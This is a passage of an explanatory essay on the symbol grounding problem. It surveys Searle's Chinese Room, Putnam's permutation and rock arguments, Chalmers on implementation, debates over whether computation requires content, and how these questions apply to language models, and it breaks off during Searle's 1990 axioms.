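# Symbol grounding: can computation over internal representations make a machine's behaviour about the world?

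## What it means for a machine's behaviour to be about something

Aboutness, which philosophers also call intentionality, is the property a belief has when it concerns the rain, or a map has when it shows the streets of a town. Whether a machine can have it is a central question in the philosophy of mind, and computers made the question sharper. A computer transforms patterns by rules, and a programmer can write those rules in full without mentioning what the patterns stand for. Yet the resulting patterns can look like remarks about the weather or a patient's blood pressure. The puzzle of what could connect the patterns to these things is usually called the symbol grounding problem, after *The Symbol Grounding Problem* by the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990). It first arose for hand-written programs and has returned with language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots.

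### A program that answers questions about restaurants

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs meant to follow simple stories as people do. The philosopher John Searle (1980) gave an example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. A man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, readers answer no, though the story doesn't say. In another version the hamburger pleases him and he tips the waitress generously before paying, and readers answer yes. Schank's programs printed the same answers. The programmers had stored the general information about restaurants that people bring to such a story in an outline called a script, and the program used it to fill in what the story left out.

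Those answers may have been about restaurants, or they may only have looked that way to the people reading them. One can argue that they were about restaurants, because the program's answer depended on the right features of the story, changed when those features changed, and went beyond anything in the text. But no hamburger had ever played any part in the program's workings. The word was a string of letters that the program matched to other strings of letters, and the people at Yale supplied its connection to food. Searle took this second view. He rejected the claim that the machine literally understands the story, which he was careful not to attribute to Schank himself, and concluded that it understands "exactly nothing", the same as a car or an adding machine.

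### Aboutness, content and reference

Intentionality is the property of being about something. The word often misleads people at first, because it has no special connection to doing things on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces it to the Latin *tendere*, which suggests a mind aimed at its objects like a bow at a target. An intention to go shopping is about something, but so are a belief, a fear and a hope. Things outside the mind can have intentionality too. Alongside a belief about the weather in South Bend, Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, lists a person's name, the blue line that marks a river on a map, and the needle of a fuel gauge, which is about the petrol in the tank. Most things have no intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that an iceberg is not about anything, though a belief can be about icebergs.

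Aboutness is hard to explain as an ordinary physical relation for two reasons. First, a state can be about something that does not exist. One person can kiss another only if both exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, and "Zeus" is a meaningful name with no bearer. Second, a state that is about something can be wrong. A fuel gauge that reads half when the tank is empty is wrong, whereas a stone that has rolled to an unusual place is not wrong about anything. Any theory on which a state is about whatever causes it will have trouble explaining both features.

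The reference of a state or symbol is what it picks out. Its content is how it represents that thing, which can be correct or incorrect. Two phrases can have the same reference but different content. For example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of exactly the same animals but describe them differently. The customer in Schank's restaurant story is fictional, so there is no particular hamburger to refer to. The question is whether the program's word "hamburger" picks out hamburgers in general, and whether its answer "no" has the content that the man did not eat one. A state inside the machine would be a representation in the relevant sense if it stood for hamburgers, guided what the machine did and could be wrong about them.

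### Syntax, semantics and borrowed meaning

Syntax covers the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them, regardless of meaning. Semantics covers what the symbols mean or refer to. A typesetter who knows no Greek can still use syntax alone to check that every letter in a Greek text matches the manuscript. Searle holds that computers work only on syntax. A computer asked for two plus two prints "4", but on his account it does not know that "4" means four, or that it means anything. He adds that a belief has no particular shape, since the belief that it is raining is the same whether its owner would express it in English or in French.

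The symbol "4" means four to us, just as the marks in a book have meaning because people wrote them and people read them. Meaning that depends on an interpreter is derived. Intrinsic meaning is meaning that a state has for or within the system itself, whether or not anybody interprets it, and a person's thought about lunch seems to have it. Harnad calls the meaning of a computer's symbols "parasitic" on the meanings in human heads. Speaks describes the resulting research programme, which is to explain the meaning of words by the thoughts and purposes of speakers, and then to explain how thoughts can be about things without appealing to a further interpreter.

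Some philosophers reject this contrast. They think human meaning is as borrowed as a machine's, because brains are devices that got their purposes from natural selection. But even they have to explain why a thought about lunch differs from the word "lunch" on a menu. The dispute over machines is largely about whether a program's internal states are more like the thought or the word.

### Formal symbol systems

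An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure specified independently of the material that carries it out. A program is an algorithm written in a form that some machine can run. As an example of this independence from material, Searle cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

The argument began with a kind of program called a formal symbol system. Column addition, as children learn it, is a simple example. The digits are arbitrary marks, and any ten shapes would do. Explicit rules determine which mark to write under which and when to carry, and a teacher can write those rules down as strings of marks too. The rules depend only on the marks' shapes. They combine simple marks such as "7" and "5" into composite strings such as "75", and take them apart again. The whole scheme also has a consistent interpretation,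 in which the strings stand for numbers and every correct manipulation yields a true sum.

Harnad gives eight criteria for a symbol system: arbitrary physical tokens; explicit rules for manipulating them; rules that are themselves made of tokens; manipulation based only on the tokens' shape; combination and recombination of tokens; simple tokens; composite strings of tokens; and a systematic interpretation of the whole. He requires all eight because otherwise nearly everything would qualify. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but that rule isn't stored anywhere inside it.

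The last criterion requires only that someone *could* interpret the system as being about numbers or restaurants, not that the system itself have that interpretation.

### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains physical patterns, called symbols, which make up larger expressions, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. Their physical symbol system hypothesis, one of the strongest claims made for such systems, is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". They meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and that any such system, if it is large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence.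 By "general intelligent action" they meant behaviour of human scope, in which the system can act in any real situation in a way that suits its ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

They offered this as an empirical law, modelled on the cell doctrine in biology, and said it could be false. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) gives two reasons why the necessity half once looked plausible. Human beings, the one clear case of general intelligence, seemed to be symbol systems, and no rival approach to building intelligent machines worked nearly as well.

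Newell and Simon did account for the world outside the machine, though critics sometimes write as if they had forgotten it. Under their definition, an expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Schank's program does rather badly by that standard. Its word "hamburger" gives it access to other stored expressions, but no hamburger ever directly affected what it printed. Newell and Simon's hypothesis is also a claim about action, so it could be true even if Searle is right that programs understand nothing. Searle was criticizing a bolder claim they had made in 1963, which he reports as saying that the cognition of computers is exactly the same as that of human beings.

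### Neural networks and language models

A neural network performs a task without rules written by a programmer. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Every unit adds up its weighted inputs, transforms the total and passes the result on. Training feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce its errors. A language model is a network that learns in this way to predict text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and estimates P(next token | all earlier tokens), so that after "To be or not to" it gives "be" a high probability. To make this estimate, it uses a mechanism called attention, which updates each token's vector with information from the others and so links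 "it" with the right noun. Developers then usually train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, to make it helpful and honest. In a symbol system, a symbol's shape is arbitrary, but training gives similar vectors to tokens that people use in similar ways, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) stress in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. A programmer could also read the rules in a program of Schank's day, whereas the weights of a large network (more than a hundred billion in GPT-3, a model from 2020) contain no rules that anyone can simply read off.

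Neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, which manipulate symbols by their shape, but those symbols encode individual weights and activations, and none of them stands for a hamburger. If anything in a language model stands for a hamburger, it is a pattern spread over many numbers.

These systems have removed one of the two supports for necessity, because the rival approach now does very well. Millière and Buckner report that leading models match or exceed human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. It is less clear whether this refutes the hypothesis. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a network that matched the systematic character of human thought would merely implement a symbol system in unusual materials. Researchers have since found circuits in small trained networks that track variables much as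 a symbolic program does, but they still disagree about what to call them.

### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether a chatbot "really knows" what a hamburger is could be asking any of four things.

The easiest thing to test about a machine's behaviour is whether it performs well, but good performance is weak evidence for anything further. Searle's desk adding machine calculates correctly, yet he takes it to have no aboutness at all. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up replies in a table of every possible exchange. Millière and Buckner note that real language models differ from this machine because they produce text absent from their training data. They also warn against concluding from a failed test that a system lacks the ability being tested, since it can fail for unrelated reasons.

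Saying that an internal state has content is a more modest claim than saying that the machine understands something. A fuel gauge has derived content, and nobody thinks it has a mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have states with intrinsic meaning, but they take no position on whether those models understand anything. They think content may be a step towards understanding but is unlikely to be enough for it.

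Understanding belongs to a whole system, and there is no agreed account of what it takes. Searle thought his argument did not need one, only clear cases of understanding and of its absence. He understood English fully, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this leaves the central notion unexplained. Their objection seems fair, though people can often recognise a clear case of something without being able to define it.

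Another question is whether the system is conscious, that is, whether it has any experience. One survey that Millière and Buckner cite found that 67 per cent of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Most philosophers and cognitive scientists who have studied the question think current language models are unlikely to be conscious. That would settle the question of content only if content depended on experience, which is disputed.

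### The main positions

The rival accounts of where aboutness comes from differ most plainly over what Schank's program would need before its "no" could be about a hamburger. Searle, whose Chinese Room argument is the best-known attack on the idea that a program could be enough, would require it to run on something with the causal powers of a brain. Those who locate meaning in conceptual role, the part a state plays in inference and action within a whole system, would require a far richer set of connections than one script provides. Harnad would require the ability to pick out hamburgers through the senses. According to teleosemantics, a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to carry information about, so the program would need the right history of selection. Other philosophers look to the history of words, and hold that a machine can inherit the reference of "hamburger"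 from the people whose usage it continues. Advocates of embodiment would require a body that continually interacts with its surroundings, and some of them doubt that such a body needs internal representations at all. Interpretationists would credit the program with beliefs about hamburgers if doing so gave the best explanation of its behaviour. Some hold that the word can't mean anything to a machine that has no conscious experience.

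## Why a program alone does not fix what it is about

A formal symbol system must allow a systematic interpretation, but it may allow more than one. If Schank's program does, we need to explain why the interpretation about restaurants is right and another is wrong. The same problem arises even with a single electronic component.

### One component, several functions

Suppose a device has two inputs and one output, each always at 0 or 5 volts. The output is 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. In 2010 the philosopher Mark Sprevak asked whether such a device is an AND gate or an OR gate, a puzzle that Dewhurst takes up in *Rejecting the Received View*. An AND gate gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 0 only when both inputs are 0.

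| Input a | Input b | Output | Reading with 5V as 1 | Reading with 5V as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0V | 0V | 0V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0V | 5V | 0V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5V | 0V | 0V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5V | 5V | 5V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Suppose a device outputs 5 volts only when both of its inputs are at 5 volts. It is an AND gate if 5 volts means 1, and an OR gate if 5 volts means 0. The voltages are the only physical facts about what the device does, and they fit both readings equally well. Engineers choose between the readings by convention. They could even use different conventions for the inputs and the output. If 5 volts means 1 at the inputs and 0 at the output, the device computes "not both", and with the opposite choice it computes "neither".

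Adding more gates doesn't remove the ambiguity. By De Morgan's law, "not (a and b)" is equivalent to "(not a) or (not b)", so swapping 0 and 1 throughout a circuit turns every AND into an OR and every OR into an AND, and leaves every NOT unchanged. Even a processor with a billion gates therefore has a second reading as consistent as the first. Some circuits also compute the same function after the swap. For example, a circuit that outputs the majority value of its three inputs still does so, though every wire that carried a 1 now carries a 0.

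Arithmetic offers similar cases. *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (Rapaport, 2015) takes two of them from the philosopher Michael Rescorla. A machine that doubles the number of strokes on a tape computes 2n if n strokes stand for the number n. Some textbooks instead write n as n + 1 strokes, so that zero gets a visible mark. The number 3 is then written as four strokes, and the machine turns them into eight, which stand for 7, so it computes 2n + 1. Other textbooks use the extra stroke for inputs only. The eight strokes then stand for 8, and the machine computes 2n + 2.

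Rescorla's other case shows that even whether a machine has made a mistake can depend on how its numerals are read. A program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers receives the numerals "115" and "20" and prints "5". In ordinary base-10 notation that is correct. To people who count in base 13, the same numerals mean 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so for them the answer is wrong. Rapaport objects that a real system can store a setting for the base, convert the numerals into binary patterns and the result back into numerals, and so serve both groups correctly with the same code. That is true, and programs can therefore handle notation better than the example suggests. But the setting only determines how the machine turns some patterns into others, which doesn't explain why the binary patterns count as numbers.

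### The war, the chess game and the programmer's labels

Such ambiguity can also affect programs for subjects richer than bare logic and numbers. Jerry Fodor gave an example in 1978, following a suggestion by Georges Rey. One program simulates the Six Day War of 1967 and another plays chess. A programmer compiles each of them, translating it into the elementary instructions that a particular machine can carry out. Suppose the two sets of instructions turn out to be identical. A machine running the war program would then pass through the same internal states, in the same order, as a machine running the chess program. The source text might contain words such as "tank" and "bishop", but compiling removes them.

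Such a coincidence would be extraordinary, but the argument only needs it to be possible. Some real cases come fairly close. Rapaport mentions a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that, with a few changes, also solves Sudoku puzzles. He asks whether such cases involve one algorithm or two. If an algorithm is an instruction of the form "do P", there is only one. If it has the form "to achieve goal G, do P", there are two, because the goals differ. Both uses of the word are reasonable, but the second includes a goal that nobody could work out from the steps alone.

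The labels that compiling removes have misled people who build programs. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that researchers gave their routines names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" and then credited the routines with what the names suggested. He proposed that a researcher whose main loop is called "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands anything. He called the habit "wishful mnemonics". According to the blog post *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has revived the phrase as the name of one of several fallacies in thinking about AI.

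A program based on Schank's restaurant script might contain a rule like "if x orders y, and y arrives burnt, and x leaves without paying, then x did not eat y". Relabelling its terms turns the rule into "if G1(x, y) and G2(y) and G3(x), then not G4(x, y)". The program works exactly as before, apart from the words it prints. But the rule would now fit a shopper who orders a sofa, finds it torn on delivery, refuses to pay and does not keep it just as well.

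McDermott's test is useful mainly against bad evidence. Replacing the names of a program's symbols removes a clue that readers were relying on, but it doesn't change the machine or its surroundings. Similarly, calling a patient's hunger circuits "G0034" would not make the patient less hungry. So a program that fails the test may still have states with content, but its builder needs a better reason than the names to think so.

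### Rearranging the world under the words

Hilary Putnam showed, most famously in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), that in a precise sense adding rules to a program cannot narrow its possible readings to one. His result answers a natural objection to the sofa example. The objection is that one rule fits many situations, but a program with a million rules about food, money, manners and furniture might fit only the actual world, because each added rule would exclude some rival readings. A domain of three objects is enough to show how this objection fails.

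Suppose the world contains only Ann, Bob and a hamburger, and Ann ordered the hamburger. A small language has names for all three, the predicate "is a person" and the relation "ordered". Let π be the mapping that takes Ann to Bob, Bob to the hamburger and the hamburger to Ann. In a second interpretation of the language, each name refers to the object that π assigns to the name's original bearer, so "Ann" refers to Bob, and the predicate and the relation are changed to match.

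| Expression | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | Bob |
| "Bob" | Bob | the hamburger |
| "the burger" | the hamburger | Ann |
| "is a person" | true of Ann and Bob | true of Bob and the hamburger |
| "ordered" | holds from Ann to the hamburger | holds from Bob to Ann |

"Ann ordered the burger" is true on the first interpretation. On the second, "Ann" refers to Bob, "the burger" refers to Ann, and "ordered" relates Bob to Ann, so the sentence is true again. "The burger is a person" is false on both. On the second, "is a person" applies to Bob and the hamburger, but "the burger" refers to Ann. "Some person ordered nothing" is true on both, because of Bob on the first and the hamburger on the second.

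The proof that this works for every sentence goes as follows. Let I(a) be what the name a picks out on the first interpretation, and let I(P) be the set of objects, or ordered lists of objects, of which the predicate P is true. The second interpretation, J, satisfies two rules:

J(a) = π(I(a))

J(P) = {(π(d₁), …, π(dₙ)) : (d₁, …, dₙ) is in I(P)}

A sentence that applies a predicate P to names is true under J exactly when the list of shifted objects is in J(P). Since π never sends two different objects to the same one, this happens exactly when the original list is in I(P), which is what makes the sentence true under I. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because those depend only on the truth values of their parts. If an object d makes "some x is P" true under I, then π(d) makes it true under J. Conversely, every object in the domain is π(d) for exactly one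 d, so any example under J comes from an example under I. "Every x is P" means that no x fails to be P, so the results for "not" and "some" cover it. Longer sentences are handled by repeating these steps, with each variable treated as a temporary name.

The proof works for any number of objects. Three objects allow six arrangements, including the original one, and ten allow more than three million. Adding sentences does not rule out the other interpretations, because the proof covers everything the language can express. The result also applies to programs, even though a program is not itself a list of true sentences. If a program's rules never lead from truths to a falsehood on the first interpretation, they never do so on the second, because every sentence has the same truth value on both. The program also runs exactly as before, because a permutation changes no symbol's shape.

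Logicians call two interpretations isomorphic when they match in this way, object for object and relation for relation. Schweizer, in *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind*, says that a formal theory can at best fix its interpretation up to isomorphism. Most theories cannot do even that. He points out that the standard first-order axioms of arithmetic are also true of structures that are not isomorphic to the ordinary numbers. He asks how a program for processing Chinese could fix the meanings of Chinese words when axioms written specially for arithmetic cannot fix the numbers.

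The second interpretation is perverse, since no one would use "is a person" for Bob and a hamburger. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1984 that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, and that words refer to the natural groupings when possible. Others hold that causal links between words and things narrow the interpretations. Either answer might be right, but both rely on facts about the world outside the symbols. The permutation result concerns only what the symbols and their rules can determine without those facts.

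### Newman's objection

The permutation leaves the same three things in the world and redistributes the words among them. The mathematician Max Newman had raised a broader difficulty in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. Russell had argued that people know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and not what the parts or relations are like in themselves. Newman replied that people would then know almost nothing about the world, because for any structure, a large enough collection of things will have some set of relations with that structure.

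Suppose someone claims that the world has the structure of the restaurant example, in which one item bears a certain relation to a second, and a third is left out. Any three teaspoons can be given this structure if we assign one to each position and define a relation that holds only from the first teaspoon to the second. The same method works for a structure with a million positions and any million objects. So the claim that some relations with this structure exist implies only how many things there must be. Russell accepted this point in a letter to Newman.

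Newman's argument bears on theories of structural representation, which hold that a machine's internal states are about restaurants when they share the structure of restaurants, as a map shares the structure of a town. According to Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, the central difficulty for these theories is that structural resemblance is too easy to find. Resemblance also holds where representation does not. A town resembles its map as much as the map resembles the town, but the town does not represent the map. Everything also resembles itself, but most things do not represent themselves.

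Defenders can reply that only real relations, such as distances or causes, should count, and not arbitrary ones like the one among the teaspoons. Matching a structure then takes more than having the right number of things, and it is significant that a street map matches the actual distances in a town. This is a good reply, and it fits what people ordinarily mean by structure. But it depends on specifying which relations matter, and that information is not part of the structure.

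### The wall and the rock

The arguments so far have questioned only what a machine's symbols mean, but a bolder argument questions whether it is a plain fact that the machine runs a certain program. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle separated the title question from whether the mind is a program, an idea he had attacked ten years earlier. He came to hold that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". Electrons and voltages exist whatever anyone thinks about them, but on his view they are 0s and 1s only because somebody treats them that way. His best-known example was the wall behind him. As Shagrir recalls in *Computation implementation cognition*, Searle took it to implement WordStar, a word processor of the time, because a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements will match the steps of the program.

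Putnam had published a proof of a similar claim in 1988, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. It concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and rules for passing from one to the next. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B over four minutes. During the same four minutes, a rock's temperature changes and its surroundings act on it, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Call its states in the four minutes r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. Now define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄". By these definitions, the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. The same method works for any run of any automaton, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary object realises every finite automaton.

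If that is right, it is a serious problem for the view that running the right program is enough for a mind, because, as Shagrir observes, a human being and a rock would have the same functional organisation. It would also undermine any attempt to ground aboutness in computation, since we could not say that the restaurant program runs on a computer at Yale but not in the walls of the building.

David Chalmers replied that Putnam and Searle had an inadequate idea of what it is to run a program. In Chalmers (1994), *On implementing a computation*, he proposed that an object runs a program when its physical states cause one another in the pattern the program specifies for its formal states. An automaton's rules also cover inputs it doesn't receive. If the rule is "from A, go to B on input 1 and stay in A on input 0", then a system in A that receives a 1 must be one that *would* have stayed in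 A if it had received a 0. The rock's labels come from a record of what it actually did, so they don't guarantee anything about what it would have done if someone had kicked it in the second minute.

Chalmers (1996) conceded in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that counterfactual conditions of this kind do not solve the whole problem. An object can meet them for every automaton without inputs if it contains something like a clock, which moves steadily through new states, and something like a dial, which stays wherever it was set. Chalmers therefore turned to machines whose state has many separate parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each part must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the program specifies. Even a memory of ten binary cells has 1,024 possible states, and the system must be able to make the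 right transition from each. Engineers carefully build this organisation into computers, but rocks and walls almost certainly lack it.

The computer scientist Mark Bishop has questioned whether the unused possibilities can matter so much. Bishop (2002), *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, on which every open physical system implements the steps an automaton goes through during one particular run of limited length. If two systems go through the same steps, he argues, transitions that neither made cannot be the reason one has a mind and the other doesn't. This argument has some force for conscious experience at a moment, but much less for content. A fuel gauge jammed at half is right whenever the tank happens to be half full, but it carries no information about the fuel, because it would have shown half whatever the level was.

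Chalmers's reply seems to succeed against the claim that everything runs every program, but one system can still run several. Suppose a gate has three voltage levels, and its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and middling otherwise. The gate computes AND if the low and middle levels both count as 0, and OR if the middle and high levels both count as 1. Both descriptions match its real causal structure, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, makes the general point that very simple devices implement very different automata at once, even on strict definitions of implementation.

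Searle allowed that a tighter definition of computation, one that included causes and counterfactuals, might exclude walls as computers. He still insisted that a physical state counts as a symbol only relative to an observer. That claim raises the question of what makes a process a computation.

### Whether computation requires content

Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". On this view, which Sprevak calls the received view, what a system computes depends partly on what its states stand for. Sprevak's two-voltage gate is the main argument for it. People say that some devices compute AND and others OR, and only what the voltages stand for distinguishes the two.

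Sprevak has two further arguments. First, a machine that takes in electrical signals can do the same sum as one that takes in marbles. The machines have little in common physically, so presumably their inputs and outputs are equivalent because they stand for the same numbers. His second case resembles Fodor's. Two machines are alike except that the inputs and outputs of one are chess moves and those of the other concern the stock market. People want to say both that the machines do the same thing and that they do different things, and Sprevak thinks content can explain both reactions.

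Shagrir reaches the received view through neuroscience. Scientists often describe the brain as computing, but rarely the stomach or the solar system, although equations describe all three. He thinks this is because the brain performs tasks that scientists define by content, such as reaching for a target. If the brain subtracts the signal for the hand's position from the signal for the target's position, the result can guide the arm, because the difference between the two positions gives the direction and distance from hand to target. For Shagrir, a computational explanation shows how the mathematical relation between signals matches the relation between the things they represent. He agrees with Searle that describing something as a computer depends partly on perspective, but denies that what the brain represents must therefore depend on perspective too.

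On the opposing side, Gualtiero Piccinini defines computation by mechanism. A computing system's components process strings of digits, and a digit is a state that the processor always treats in the same way. In the two-voltage gate, 5 volts and 0 volts are different digits because the gate responds to them differently, and no one needs to decide which of them means 1. Dewhurst defends this account and accepts its consequences. The gate, considered only as a computing device, computes neither AND nor OR. The chess machine and the stock-market machine perform the same computation if their internal processing is the same, whatever people use them for. Two machines that give the same answers to the same sums may perform different computations if they work differently inside. This account answers Searle fairly directly, since the way a processor treats its digits does not depend on an observer.

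Dewhurst also argues that the received view would make computation depend on observers. He borrows Daniel Dennett's example of a vending machine built for American quarters that also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, which have the same size, shape and weight. A switch inside turns on for either coin. Dewhurst says that whether the switch stands for quarters or balboas depends on facts outside the machine, such as which country it is in. He infers that the content is relative to an observer. This inference is too quick, because the country a machine is in does not depend on an observer, any more than a rock's distance from the sea does. Dewhurst presents his case as only the beginning of an argument.

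Coelho Mollo has a different reason for leaving content out of the definition of computation. If computation already presupposes content, it can't explain where content comes from. He would reverse Fodor's slogan and begin with systems that have the function of computing, as a heart has the function of pumping. Stomachs and rocks don't have that function, so they don't count as computers. Excluding them was one of the attractions of the received view. Computation can then help explain representation.

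In *The Cognitive Basis of Computation*, Hutto, Myin and colleagues doubt both the received view of computation and the mechanistic view. They argue that the received view needs a scientific theory of content, which nobody has yet produced. The mechanistic view defines digits without reference to any particular material, and they do not see how a concrete process in the brain could manipulate anything so abstract. They suggest instead that computation depends on minds that can already work with meanings, as when people learn to do sums on paper. Their objection about abstractness seems weaker than the one about content, since a vending machine is a concrete device that sorts coins by size, whatever they are made of.

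Piccinini's definition fits ordinary usage in computer science. Schweizer's *Cognitive Computation sans Representation* gives the example of a simple machine that checks whether strings of letters obey the rules of a made-up grammar. The strings have no meaning, yet checking them is a textbook computation. Sprevak and Shagrir are right, though, that much talk of what a machine computes, including talk of AND and OR, brings in content. Whichever view is right, the computation does not supply the content. On the received view, content must already be present before there is a computation at all, and on the mechanistic view, a full account of the computation leaves content out.

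### From the program to the running machine

Searle's slogan that syntax is not sufficient for semantics can be read as a summary of these cases. The permutation proof shows that a program, taken as a set of rules for handling shapes, is compatible with many assignments of content and does not determine which one it has.

A machine running the program may still have content, even though the program alone does not fix what that content is. The letters p-a-i-n spell a word for suffering in English and a word for bread in French. The letters alone do not settle which meaning they have, but on a French baker's sign they still mean bread. Schweizer does conclude that the machine has no content, but for a different reason. Since the symbols' shapes and the hardware cause everything the machine does, he thinks content is at most a convenient gloss that theorists add from outside, in people as much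 as in machines. He is consistent in including people, because a complete diagram of a brain's neurons, with the strength of every connection, would be open to permutation in the same way as a program. Anyone who thinks that people have thoughts about lunch must therefore accept that something can have content even though a formal description of its insides does not reveal which content it has.

A running machine also has properties that its program lacks. Suppose an engineer connects the two-voltage gate to sensors on two doors, each of which gives 5 volts when its door is shut. One technician reads 5 volts as 1 and 1 as "shut", and says that the output is 1 when door a *and* door b are shut. Another reads 5 volts as 0 and 1 as "open", and says that the output is 1 when door a *or* door b is open. They disagree about which gate it is, but with the sensors connected this is only a difference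 in notation, because they agree about the doors. The wiring does not settle whether the output is about the doors or only about the magnets in the sensors, or whether it is about anything at all except to the technicians. These are questions about the machine's connection to the doors, and the program listing would be the same whatever the answers were.

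## Searle's Chinese Room argument

Putnam's permutation proof changes what the symbols stand for without changing the rules. Searle had reached a similar conclusion in 1980 by imagining himself as the computer. He thought a good way to test a theory of the mind was to ask what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory says. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed his paper with 27 commentaries, and replies have continued to appear since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the computer scientist Pat Hayes had by 1991 defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle's argument.

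### The man and the rulebook

Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and isn't even confident he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing. They then give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules because they identify symbols only by their shapes. Finally, he gets a third batch, with more English instructions for which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which shapes.

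Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script", like the outline of restaurant knowledge in Schank's programs, the second a "story", and the third "questions" about the story. They also call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program".

The same people also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers as any native speaker would. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his Chinese answers also pass for a native speaker's. But when he is asked in English whether the man ate the hamburger, he says no because he understood that the man stormed out, whereas when he is asked in Chinese, he hands back the right symbols without knowing that the story has a hamburger in it.

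Parts of Searle's thought experiment are older. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions for choosing chess moves and need not know how to play. In 1961 the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov published a story in which 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium passing binary numbers to one another. They learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. Searle added the English half of the test, in which the same person answers questions in a language he understands. Because both halves involve the same person, the difference between them can't be due to general intelligence or having the wrong sort of brain.

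### The argument of 1980

Searle used the story to argue against a thesis he called strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states, and that its program thereby explains how people do the same. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are a powerful tool for stating and testing theories of the mind. He used Schank's programs as his example because he knew them best, but he thought the same argument applied to any computer simulation of human thought.

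The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the core of the argument in roughly these steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing in Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The story supports the claim that Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese, which is very hard to deny, since he would know whether he had learned the language. Searle took his opening statement of what strong AI implies from his opponents, and the story does not support it. It isn't obvious from the wording of that statement which thing is supposed to do the understanding. Schank himself was unclear about this in a 1978 paper, where he attributed understanding to the computer in the title and to the program in the text. If the understanding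 belongs to something other than the man, his ignorance of Chinese doesn't count against it. This is the systems reply, which most critics have favoured. Searle answered that he could memorise the whole rulebook and still understand nothing.

The story also assumes that a person who follows the rulebook is running the program. Jerry Fodor denied this in 1991, proposing that in a real implementation each symbol must directly cause the next step, with no person in between. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms and complained that Fodor gave no argument for it. Searle seems right. During the Second World War, Turing wrote English instructions for human clerks, then known as "computers", who carried out calculations without needing to know what they were for. Fodor's proposal implies that those clerks were not carrying out the procedure, which is hard to believe.

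The rulebook must be more than a list of symbols to look up, which readers easily overlook. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Chinese speaker might ask for the sum of 7,823 and 4,567, or of any other two numbers. No finite book can list all the answers, so this one would have to contain a general method of addition. The man would then be doing real arithmetic, whether or not he knew it, though he would still not know Chinese.

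Searle was more cautious about strong AI's other claim, that programs explain human understanding, and admitted that he had not shown it to be false. He accepted that he might also be running a program when he understood English, but he saw no reason to believe it, and the Chinese case suggested to him that any such program had nothing to do with his understanding.

### The argument of 1990

Ten years later Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, restated the argument for readers of *Scientific American*. This version starts from general principles, which he called axioms:

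1. Computer programs are formal, which means that they have only syntax.
2. Human minds have mental contents, which means that they have semantics.
3. Syntax by itself does not constitute semantics and is not sufficient for it.
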